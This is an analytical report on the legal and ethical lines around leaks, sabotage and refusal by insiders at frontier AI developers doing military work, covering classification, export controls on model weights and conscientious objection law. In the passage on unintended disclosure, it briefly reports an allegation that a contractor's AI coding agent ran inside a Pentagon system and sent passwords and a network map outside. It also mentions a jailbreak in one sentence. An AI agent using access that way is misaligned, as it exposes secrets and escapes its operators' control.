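# Leaks and sabotage by insiders at frontier AI developers: where law and ethics draw the line

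## What insiders can do, and the questions to ask of each act

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. A few companies lead this work in the United States, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and since 2025 all four have also built tools for the American military. Their insiders are people whose job or contract gives them authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or information. They include researchers, engineers, lawyers, security staff and contractors employed by other firms. Some insiders object to military work. An objector can decline the work, report it, expose it, hand it to an outsider or damage it. Law and ethics treat these acts very differently, and much of the difference depends on facts that the first news stories tend to leave out.

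### What the staff hold

A frontier AI developer's most valuable possession is the set of files containing its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Ordinary customers use it through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, keep records and cut customers off. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids these controls and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copy.

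Staff also work with code, the software that trains the models, runs them and connects them to customers' systems. Training methods are closer to know-how, such as which data to use and in what proportions, which stages to run in which order, and which expensive experiments failed. Employees remember much of this, so they take it with them when they leave, even if they copy no files. Test results record what a model can do and how it goes wrong, such as how often it misreads an image or how easily a user can persuade it to ignore its limits. These results may be the best evidence that a model is dangerous, but a hostile reader may also learn from them how to misuse it.

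Contract terms set out what a developer has promised a customer and which uses it has ruled out, but they don't help anyone build anything. Some military contract terms became public in September 2026 without a leak. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to federal records. The pages concern July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes with uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

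One of these papers shows how hard it can be to know what a document proves. It describes a system OpenAI would supply with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would seldom turn down a military command. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the signed contract contains this wording, and that OpenAI calls the paper an early draft whose language it rejected. A separate document dated February 6 and signed by both parties indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed paper was the signed contract, then retracted this within hours. An engineer who found the same page on a company drive would have been no better able to tell which account was true.

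### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced that it would bring commercial AI onto its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the startup Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Their systems go onto Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and Level 7 supports highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The announcement describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

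Anthropic was absent because of those words. It had wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two went to court. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, writes that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September.

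The government reasons that elected leaders and their officers should decide how to fight, and that suppliers should only provide the equipment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth compared Anthropic's stance to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", as quoted in Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. But "lawful" rules out less than an engineer with doubts might suppose. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The requirement that commanders keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force comes from a department directive, and she asked whether the department planned to change it.

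Some companies say they have secured more than this. OpenAI says its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But software that proposes a target to an officer does not clearly "direct" a weapon, and staff outside a classified network have little way of knowing how people inside it interpret such a clause.

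The link to violence is also fairly direct. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military has used the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing battlefield data, for tasks including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Michael told a group of reporters including Vincent that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In June, Tucker (2026) reported a further step in the same direction in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The companies' engineers help with the adaptation. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who read the 2025 contracts for The Intercept, described them as "working in lockstep with the department of war". *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) noted that more than 600 Google employees had already signed a letter against classified work.

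### An engineer and seven possible acts

Suppose, then, an engineer in the United States whose employer has such an agreement. Her task is to adapt a general model for target selection on classified networks: the model will read intelligence reports, rank possible targets and put the list before an officer. She holds whatever clearance the job demands. After some months she concludes that the work is wrong. Perhaps she thinks the model makes too many mistakes, which further tests could confirm or refute. Perhaps she thinks no machine should rank people for killing, however accurate it is, and then no test will settle the matter. She could:

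1. refuse the task;
2. resign and criticise the work in public without revealing secrets;
3. report her concerns to an official with authority to receive them;
4. share test results with an outside evaluator without permission;
5. give a contract document to a journalist;
6. plant a hidden defect in the model;
7. hand the weights to a rival state.

The case leaves open whether the test results and the contract document are classified, because the answer changes a good deal.

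### Names for the acts

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whoever receives it and whatever the motive. The May agreements led to one immediately. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that a person familiar with one company's deal, who was not authorised to discuss it publicly, disclosed that it calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The government released The Intercept's papers in the lawsuit, so they were not a leak, although the news site TechRadar described them as "leaked" when it published Udinmwen's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (2026).

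A whistleblower is an insider who suspects wrongdoing or danger and reports it to someone who might act on it. For example, a tester might tell a federal inspector that her company concealed a failed safety test. If she tells a newspaper instead, without permission, she may be both a whistleblower and a leaker. The law shields a whistleblower from punishment only if her report is a "protected disclosure", which depends on what she reports, to whom and how.

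Espionage ordinarily means secretly gathering or passing protected information for a foreign power. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, describes Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army weapons centre who shared about 150 documents with an Israeli consular official between 1979 and 1985. Definitions vary, however. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal, reserves "espionage" for secret deliveries of classified information to a party that the spy understands to be working directly against his or her own country. Kadish's case is a doubtful fit for that definition because the two countries were so friendly, but Herbig counts it as espionage. Wilder also groups espionage and leaking as "spying", because both abuse an insider's access. That grouping is convenient in a study of psychology, but it obscures the difference between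 giving information to a reporter and giving it to a foreign intelligence service.

Sabotage means deliberately damaging, degrading or obstructing work, equipment or data, for example when a technician wipes a team's files so that a project misses its deadline. It need not involve disclosure.

Conscientious refusal is openly declining to take part in something because one believes it is wrong. For example, an engineer might tell her manager that she will not work on a weapons contract and ask for another project. She may lose her job, but she has not necessarily broken any law. Civil disobedience, on the standard account, is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law meant to change law or policy. A simple example is employees who block the company's entrance to protest against a contract and wait there for the police.

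### Six questions

These names overlap, and people choose them partly to praise or blame, so it is safer to start with six questions about the facts.

1. What information or system did the person touch? A contract page, a table of test results and a set of weights may all be confidential, but they differ in who owns the secret and what a stranger could do with it. Classification markings are only part of the answer, since harmless-looking details can reveal something secret once somebody puts them together.

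2. Who received it? The engineer's test results could go to her manager, an inspector, a member of Congress, an outside evaluator, a reporter, a competitor or a foreign intelligence officer. The file is the same each time. The recipient's duties and likely use of it are not.

3. What did the person intend or know? Wilder has a separate word, "spilling", for disclosure that nobody meant to make. A possible case is the one in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026): a contractor's personal AI coding agent allegedly ran for about two months in a Pentagon system and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. If they are true, the map could help an attacker as much as one from a spy would, but the contractor's state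 of mind would be quite different. Intention also differs from motive. A person who gives weights to a rival state in the hope of preventing a war has a peaceable motive and still knows who will receive the benefit.

4. Was a lawful channel open? It has to be open in practice: some official must have the authority to hear the complaint and the means to check it. Warren was still asking for the full contract terms two months after the May announcement, so even a senator who received the engineer's report might have had little to compare it with. It matters too whether the engineer tried the channel, and what happened when she did.

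5. What harm followed, or was risked? Luck separates the two. Homeland Security Newswire describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Nobody had to be hurt for that to be a grave risk. The episode lends weight to an engineer's worry about errors in a targeting model, and equally to worry about an error that she might add. Some harms also allow repair, while others, such as the loss of weights, do not.

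6. Was the act open or hidden? Refusal is open by definition, and a planted defect works only while nobody finds it. A leak to the press falls between them: the information becomes public but the source usually hopes to stay unknown.

The answers distinguish acts that look similar. An engineer who shares test results with an evaluator and one who hands model weights to a rival state both take files out without permission, but the files and recipients differ, and the two engineers probably expect different consequences. Refusing a task and planting a defect may each delay a project by a month, but the employer knows there is a problem to solve only if the engineer refuses.

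### What moved known American spies

The third question is easy to answer by guessing at someone's character, so it helps to look at earlier cases. Herbig's study for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, grouped by when they began. The table shows the share for whom each motive was the only or main one. "Divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause that the person put before the United States, and "disgruntlement" means resentment, usually over treatment at work.

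| Began | People | Money | Divided loyalties | Disgruntlement | Ingratiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 22% | 17% | 7% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 18% | 7% | 9% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 35% | 15% | 10% |

Money is the most common motive in every period, but only barely in the latest. People also became more likely to have more than one motive: 45 of 67 did in the latest period, against 24 of 68 in the first. Of the 50 people in the latest period whose payment is known, 34 received nothing. Lack of payment does not by itself show idealism, because across all three periods the authorities intercepted about half of the unpaid, 46 of 94, before they could deliver anything and collect. Another 24 acted from ideology or loyalty to another country or cause and did not seek payment.

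There are two reasons to be cautious about the rise of divided loyalties. Herbig attributes it partly to the wider range of offences in the latest group, which contains more people who committed offences other than classic espionage, such as leaks, export violations and economic espionage. The figures have also changed as cases accumulated. An earlier edition of the study found that ideology or allegiance was the sole or main motive for 17 of 37 spies since 1990 and money for only 10 (The Washington Times, 2008), but money is now the more common of the two.

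The study also includes a few people who were never convicted because they defected, killed themselves before prosecution or received immunity. Herbig's coders worked from published sources, without interviews, and she describes their ranking of motives as subjective. She warns that spies who have been caught tend to recall their intentions generously, so she prefers evidence from the time of the act. For the engineer, that would mean her messages, her complaints to managers and her dealings with whoever received the material, all from before anyone accused her.

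## What kind of information it is

Whether an engineer commits a crime by sharing a file depends on the file's legal category. US law has at least six categories that can apply to an AI developer's information: contractually confidential information, trade secrets, export-controlled technology, national defense information, classified information and nuclear Restricted Data. These categories come from different statutes and orders with different purposes, so one file can belong to several.

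### Company secrets

Contractually confidential information is whatever an insider has promised to keep to herself. The wording of the agreement determines what counts, and employers tend to word it broadly, so it may cover the office budget as well as the model weights. She can be fired and sued for breaking the promise, but breaking it isn't a crime in itself. An employer also can't lawfully use such a contract to stop staff from reporting crimes to the authorities.

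A trade secret has to meet a stricter test, set out in section 1839 of Title 18 of the US Code. It must be financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, which include reverse engineering and independent discovery.

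Model weights that a developer keeps on guarded servers easily qualify as a trade secret. A record of failed training runs can also qualify, since it would save a rival the cost of repeating them. A description of a model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, is less certain to qualify, because the design is no longer secret if a competitor has already published it. A memo that merely embarrasses the company fits the definition poorly, because a rival couldn't use it to build or sell anything.

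### National defense information

The Espionage Act protects information "relating to the national defense" but does not define the phrase, so the courts have had to. *Gorin v. United States* (1941) concerned Hafis Salich, a civilian investigator for US naval intelligence, who had sold the contents of reports on Japanese activities on the West Coast to Mihail Gorin, a Soviet citizen. The two men argued that the law covered only the kinds of places and things Congress had listed, such as ships and forts. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld their convictions. It interpreted "national defense" to include the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness", and left juries to decide whether particular information is connected with them.

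Read alone, that would cover almost anything useful in a war. A federal appeals court narrowed it in *United States v. Heine* (1945), where it threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, catalogues and other sources open to anyone willing to look for them. Later courts, notably in *United States v. Morison* (1988), have approved a test that also requires the government to hold the information closely and its disclosure to be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy. Prosecutors must separately prove what the accused intended or believed. A classification stamp is good evidence that the government holds something closely, but the Act does not require one.

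These cases are hard to apply to secrets that only a private company keeps. Test results showing that a model can find weaknesses in naval software surely relate to national defence. But if the government has never possessed the results or asked the company to protect them, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the government held them closely.

### Why dangerous research isn't automatically classified

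Classification is a formal decision. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for it:

1. An official with classification authority makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced or controls it.
3. The information falls under one of the subjects that the order lists, such as military plans, intelligence activities, or scientific matters relating to national security.
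4. The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The expected damage also sets the level: "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

Private research usually doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a developer, using its own money and staff, discovers that its model can plan an attack on a power grid. The discovery may be more dangerous than much classified information, but it isn't classified, and an official can't classify it simply by declaring it dangerous.

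The government can make private research eligible for classification by buying it, commissioning it or otherwise gaining control of it, usually through a contract. A classified contract comes with guidance on which facts are secret, and the contractor's staff must mark new documents accordingly. Renting an existing model to the Pentagon doesn't make the model classified, but retraining a copy on secret intelligence reports probably does make that copy classified, since its weights can retain traces of the reports that a skilled person might extract.

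The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. An export rule that limits who may receive a company's model would not make the model classified, because the company, not an agency, originated it.

Government testing can put similar facts into different categories. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a June 2 executive order that told agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. If an agency and a developer test the same model and get the same alarming result, the agency can classify its report, while the developer's remains a company document. An employee who has read both would still be unwise to publish the company's version without legal advice, because that might confirm what the agency found.

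Patents are an exception to the general freedom of private research. If a company applies for one, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order the company to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in it.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear information has its own legal regime. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data means all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it, and stays secret until the government removes it from the category. The definition makes no exception for data that private people produce.

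It is unclear how far the government could enforce this against private people. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had written from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

This law can apply to AI developers when they test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. If the model produces a design detail that is correct and secret, the tester may have Restricted Data on her screen, even though she has no clearance and no government file was involved. But the Act covers only nuclear matters, so a model's weights are not Restricted Data merely because the model is powerful.

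### When telling a colleague counts as exporting

Export law reaches much more of a developer's work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which have long covered more than goods. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that they include software, source code and electronic transmissions of non-public technical data. In the regulations, "technology" means information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item they cover.

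Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Many unpublished commercial secrets come under export regulations but can go to most countries without a licence. The regulations mostly don't cover published information, but it is much less clear that a leaker could avoid them by posting the owner's secrets online herself.

Under the "deemed export" rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco describes controlled code aloud to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, she has exported it to India. This is illegal only if sending the same technology to India would need a licence that nobody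 has obtained. The rule does not apply if the colleague has US citizenship or a green card.

The colleague also has to receive something of substance. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals no technology. An engineer who gives an outside evaluator a summary score has probably released much less than one who hands over working attack code. The nationality of the evaluator's staff matters in either case.

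Software for choosing targets may also come under the State Department's arms-export rules. These have their own version of the deemed export, which treats disclosing controlled technical data to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person holds or has held citizenship.

### Controls on weights, from 2025 to now

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on the weights of some "closed-weight" models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. It applied to models that had taken at least 10^26 computing operations to train. The rule gave these weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091, in which E stands for technology. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a companion "foreign direct product" rule,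 which extends US control to certain items produced abroad.

The Trump administration never enforced the control. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Some accounts shorten this history, such as Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which says that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

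On June 12, 2026, the government instead used a letter to control two models. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most powerful models, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

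The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can do this without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments, so a model's legal status can change within hours, before most of the staff know about the letter. Harvard Law Review found Commerce's choice of legal authority odd. Commerce cited a section on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality, and it did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

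Whether the law supported the order depends on what a foreigner receives. Rozenshtein thinks export control applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. These could include researchers the company needs to repair the model.

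Access for ordinary customers is a weaker case, since they see only the model's answers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and the deemed-export rule excludes object code (the machine-readable form of a program), even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Commerce could answer that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, the comparison with object code weakens this argument, since the possibility of difficult reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release either. Commerce could, however, cite Anthropic's own warnings about foreign laboratories distilling its models.

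Another theory treats each answer as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. That might cover a working cyberattack, but it is unlikely to cover a harmless answer such as a recipe. The letter also named the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

On June 26, the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on June 30, a week after Legion LegalTech, a firm with developers in Canada, sued. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lau and colleagues add that the department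 "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company does not meet its commitments.

The 2025 rule formally ended on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule removed entry 4E091 and the companion rule on foreign-produced weights. The new rule focuses on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies use remotely through data centres in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the coverage of remote use a significant exception to earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity is not subject to the regulations. The new rule does not control remote access to models, though it may make such controls easier to imagine.

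As of late November 2026, no entry on the control list is specific to model weights, and no licence requirement remains from the June letter. The general rules still apply to unpublished weights. An engineer who passed them to Chinese military intelligence would need a licence, and no official would grant one. BIS can also send another letter at any time.

Review of new models before release is voluntary, and the June 2 order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that would make reviews mandatory. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the present system is, since it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

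Any new licensing regime for weights might also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

### Six items and their likely categories

The table applies these tests to things an insider might take. The middle column covers a private developer working for itself, and the last column shows what government involvement could add.

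| Item | Likely category in private work | What government involvement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Contractually confidential; trade secret; subject to general export rules if unpublished | Classified and national defense information, if engineers retrain the model on secret data |
| Training code | Contractually confidential; trade secret, except for open-source parts; source code under export rules | Classified, or subject to arms-export rules, if it reveals or serves a military system |
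| Architecture description | Contractually confidential; trade secret unless competitors know the design; possibly export-controlled technology | Classified, if it exposes how a secret system works or fails |
| Results of a dangerous-capability test | Contractually confidential; sometimes a trade secret; export-controlled if detailed enough to help build a controlled item; Restricted Data if they contain nuclear weapons design | Classified, if an agency runs the test or commissions it |
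| Terms of a military contract | Does not arise without a government customer | Contractually confidential; prices may be trade secrets; classified if the terms reveal secret operations or capabilities |
| Evidence of a crime | No category of its own; it keeps the category of the document that contains it | The same, though officials may not classify information in order to conceal a crime |

The last row often surprises people, because a document that records a crime can still be classified or contain trade secrets. An email in which a manager orders staff to falsify a safety test may also describe the model's architecture, and the order does not remove trade secret protection from that description. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, but a properly classified report remains classified even if it records a crime. The criminal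 content affects where the insider may lawfully take the document more than it affects what kind of information the document contains.

The contract pages that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit are public, so their contents are no longer trade secrets, although other clauses of the same agreements may still be. Some government papers are marked "controlled unclassified information", which restricts how people handle them without making them classified.

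For the engineer adapting a model for target selection, the legal status of test results may depend as much on when she produced them as on what they contain. Suppose she measured how often the general model misread satellite images in March, before her employer had any military contract. Her table of errors is confidential company information and perhaps a trade secret. In June she repeats the test for the Pentagon with classified images, and the new table shows which kinds of target the system tends to miss. The contract's guidance may well classify that table as secret, and a jury could find that it is national defense information even if she forgot to mark it. If she pastes both tables into one spreadsheet, she should treat the whole spreadsheet as classified.

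## Refusing to do military AI work

An engineer who openly refuses a task takes no files and reveals no secrets, so it doesn't matter how the law classifies the material. Refusing a private employer's instruction is not in itself a crime, and no American court would order her to do the work. Pretending to comply while deliberately working badly is closer to sabotage. The main risk of open refusal is dismissal, and whether the law protects her depends largely on why she objects and how easily her employer can reassign the work.

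### What American law protects

Most American employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A private employer can therefore usually dismiss an engineer for declining a military project, even if she declines politely and offers to do any other work.

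The most useful exception is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It requires employers with at least 15 staff to accommodate a worker's religious beliefs unless this would cause "undue hardship". For decades many lower courts treated almost any cost as undue hardship. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which concerned an evangelical Christian postal worker who would not work on Sundays. An employer must now show that the burden would be substantial in the overall context of its business, and it can't count colleagues' hostility to the worker's religion as part of that burden.

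Title VII can protect an engineer who doesn't believe in God. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, counts "moral or ethical beliefs as to what is right and wrong" as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views. It excludes purely political opinions and personal preferences. An engineer who believes that no machine should rank people for killing has a plausible claim, especially if she has acted on the same belief elsewhere in her life. Title VII doesn't protect her if she objects because the model misreads too many satellite images, since that is a technical judgement. Many objections mix moral conviction with dislike of a government's policies, and an employer's lawyers will emphasise the dislike of policy.

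The engineer must tell her employer about the conflict, and she can't insist on the solution she likes best. A developer with hundreds of civilian projects would struggle to show that moving her is a substantial burden, unless perhaps she is one of two people who understand an essential component. A contractor whose 20 employees all work on targeting software could show this much more easily.

Courts are fairly tolerant about where a sincere objector draws the line. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that made sheet steel. When it closed, his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. All the remaining departments made weapons too, so he quit, and the state refused him unemployment benefits. Thomas had said he could in good conscience make steel that someone else might turn into weapons, and another Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with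 making the turrets. The Supreme Court still ruled for him in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), because judges should not decide which believer has understood the faith correctly or whether the line is sensible. The ruling entitled Thomas to benefits from the state but did not give him his old job back. It also rested on the constitutional protection of religion, so an engineer with secular beliefs can't be sure of the same result.

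Professional ethics offers less protection than engineers might hope. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, opposed testing a medicine for infants because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project and she resigned, believing that it had demoted her. In *Pierce v. Ortho* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a dismissal can be unlawful if it violates a clear mandate of public policy, which a professional code can sometimes supply. But it ruled against Pierce, because no test on humans could start without the approval of the Food and Drug Administration and it saw the dispute as an honest disagreement between doctors about an unfinished drug. The court also said that personal morals, as distinct from professional ethics, don't entitle an employee to refuse research and keep the job.

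An AI engineer's position is weaker than Pierce's. The main computing societies' codes tell members to avoid harm and protect the public, but none clearly forbids work on weapons, and a person can build AI systems without belonging to any society. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, is stricter than New Jersey because its courts require the public policy behind a wrongful-dismissal claim to be grounded in a constitution, a statute or a regulation. An engineer fired for refusing to falsify a safety report to the government can probably identify such a law, but one fired for refusing to work on a lawful targeting project probably can't. California also bars employers from controlling their staff's political activities, which may help an engineer who campaigns against military AI in her own time, though it gives her no right to decline assignments.

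### Germany and Britain

German law gives more weight to conscience. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of doctors whom a pharmaceutical company had dismissed after they refused to help develop an anti-nausea drug. According to a company document, the drug might be useful for treating soldiers with radiation sickness in a nuclear war, and the doctors did not want to make such a war easier to fight. The court held that an employer's instructions must be fair to both sides, and that an order which forces someone into a serious conflict of conscience may be unfair. Judges should ask whether the conflict is genuine, without deciding whether the employee's moral view is correct.

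An objector can still be dismissed in some cases. The court also considered whether the employee should have expected such work when taking the job, how much the employer needed that employee in particular to do it, and whether similar conflicts were likely to recur. If the company has no other suitable work, it may still be able to dismiss the objector. Under this approach, someone who joined a general AI developer before it had any military customers has a better case than someone who joined a weapons manufacturer. This distinction seems sensible because frontier developers have changed their policies on military work much faster than most people change jobs.

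In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical belief as well as religion. The leading case, *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), concerned a manager who believed that people have a moral duty to prevent catastrophic climate change. The appeal tribunal required a belief to be genuine, to concern a weighty aspect of human life, to be serious and coherent, and to be worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the present state of information. Pacifism can qualify. An engineer's view that a particular model isn't accurate enough would probably fail, because new test results could change it.

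British law has no direct equivalent of the American duty to accommodate. The engineer would normally argue that a rule requiring everyone to accept military assignments puts people with her belief at a disadvantage, and the employer could reply that the rule is a proportionate way to meet a legitimate need. As in the United States, much would depend on whether someone else could do the work.

### Objecting to one war or one use

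A selective objector accepts some military work but rejects a particular war, weapon or use. The law of military service has usually treated such people worse than pacifists, although many selective objectors have thought about the matter just as carefully.

The American draft law exempted people whose "religious training and belief" made them oppose "war in any form". The Supreme Court interpreted the first phrase very broadly. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), it accepted any sincere belief that occupies the same place in a person's life as belief in God does for others. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), it exempted a man who had struck the reference to religion from his application. But in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Court kept the second phrase as strict as before and ruled against two men who objected to particular wars. Guy Gillette would have fought to defend the country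 but considered the Vietnam War unjust, and Louis Negre, a Catholic, relied on his church's teaching about just and unjust wars.

The Court's reasons were mostly administrative. An objection to one war depends on facts that change, such as the war's aims and how the army is fighting it. Draft boards would have trouble separating conscience from ordinary political disagreement, and articulate applicants might do better than equally sincere people who explained themselves badly. These concerns have some merit, but they don't show that selective objectors are less sincere. A Catholic who applies just-war teaching must examine each war separately, so the rule can deny him an exemption even when his objection comes from his religion.

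International law leaves open whether people have a right to refuse to fight in a particular war if they don't object to all wars. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of conscience without mentioning military service. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, concluded in 1993 that a right to object can be derived from Article 18, since a duty to use lethal force may seriously conflict with a person's beliefs. It did not make clear whether that right covers selective objectors. Australia's conscription law has recognised objection to a particular war since 1992, though the country has not conscripted anyone in that time.

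A German case closely resembles the engineer's. Florian Pfaff, a major in the German army, refused in 2003 to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him. The Federal Administrative Court cleared him in 2005, holding that his freedom of conscience protected the refusal even though he was a professional soldier who did not reject all war.

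*Gillette* doesn't apply directly to an American engineer, because she is not a conscript. Title VII has no equivalent of the words "war in any form", and Thomas himself accepted some indirect contributions to weapons. The practical difficulty is proof. An engineer who will help with missile defence and battlefield medicine but not with target selection must explain why the difference is moral and not political, and her employer may say that her view will change with the next administration. But she is easier to accommodate than a pacifist, because she will do most of the work. She would be wise to write down her objection early and in stable terms. An objection such as "I won't help choose people to kill" will last longer than a complaint about a particular operation.

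### Protesting together

Labour law may protect employees who object as a group. The National Labor Relations Act covers private-sector workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. It excludes supervisors and managers, including many senior researchers who run teams. The protest must also be reasonably connected to the workers' interests as employees. A petition for the right to transfer out of weapons projects meets this test, but one asking the company to stop selling to a particular army is much less certain to, since it may have nothing to do with the signers' own work.

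Legal protection also depends on how workers refuse. The Supreme Court held in 1939, in *NLRB v. Fansteel*, that an employer could dismiss strikers who had occupied its factory. Workers who strike together are normally protected, but they can lose that protection if they stay at work on full pay and refuse only the tasks they dislike, which labour law treats as a "partial strike". A team that jointly refuses its military assignment but keeps doing its other work may therefore be less secure than one that walks out.

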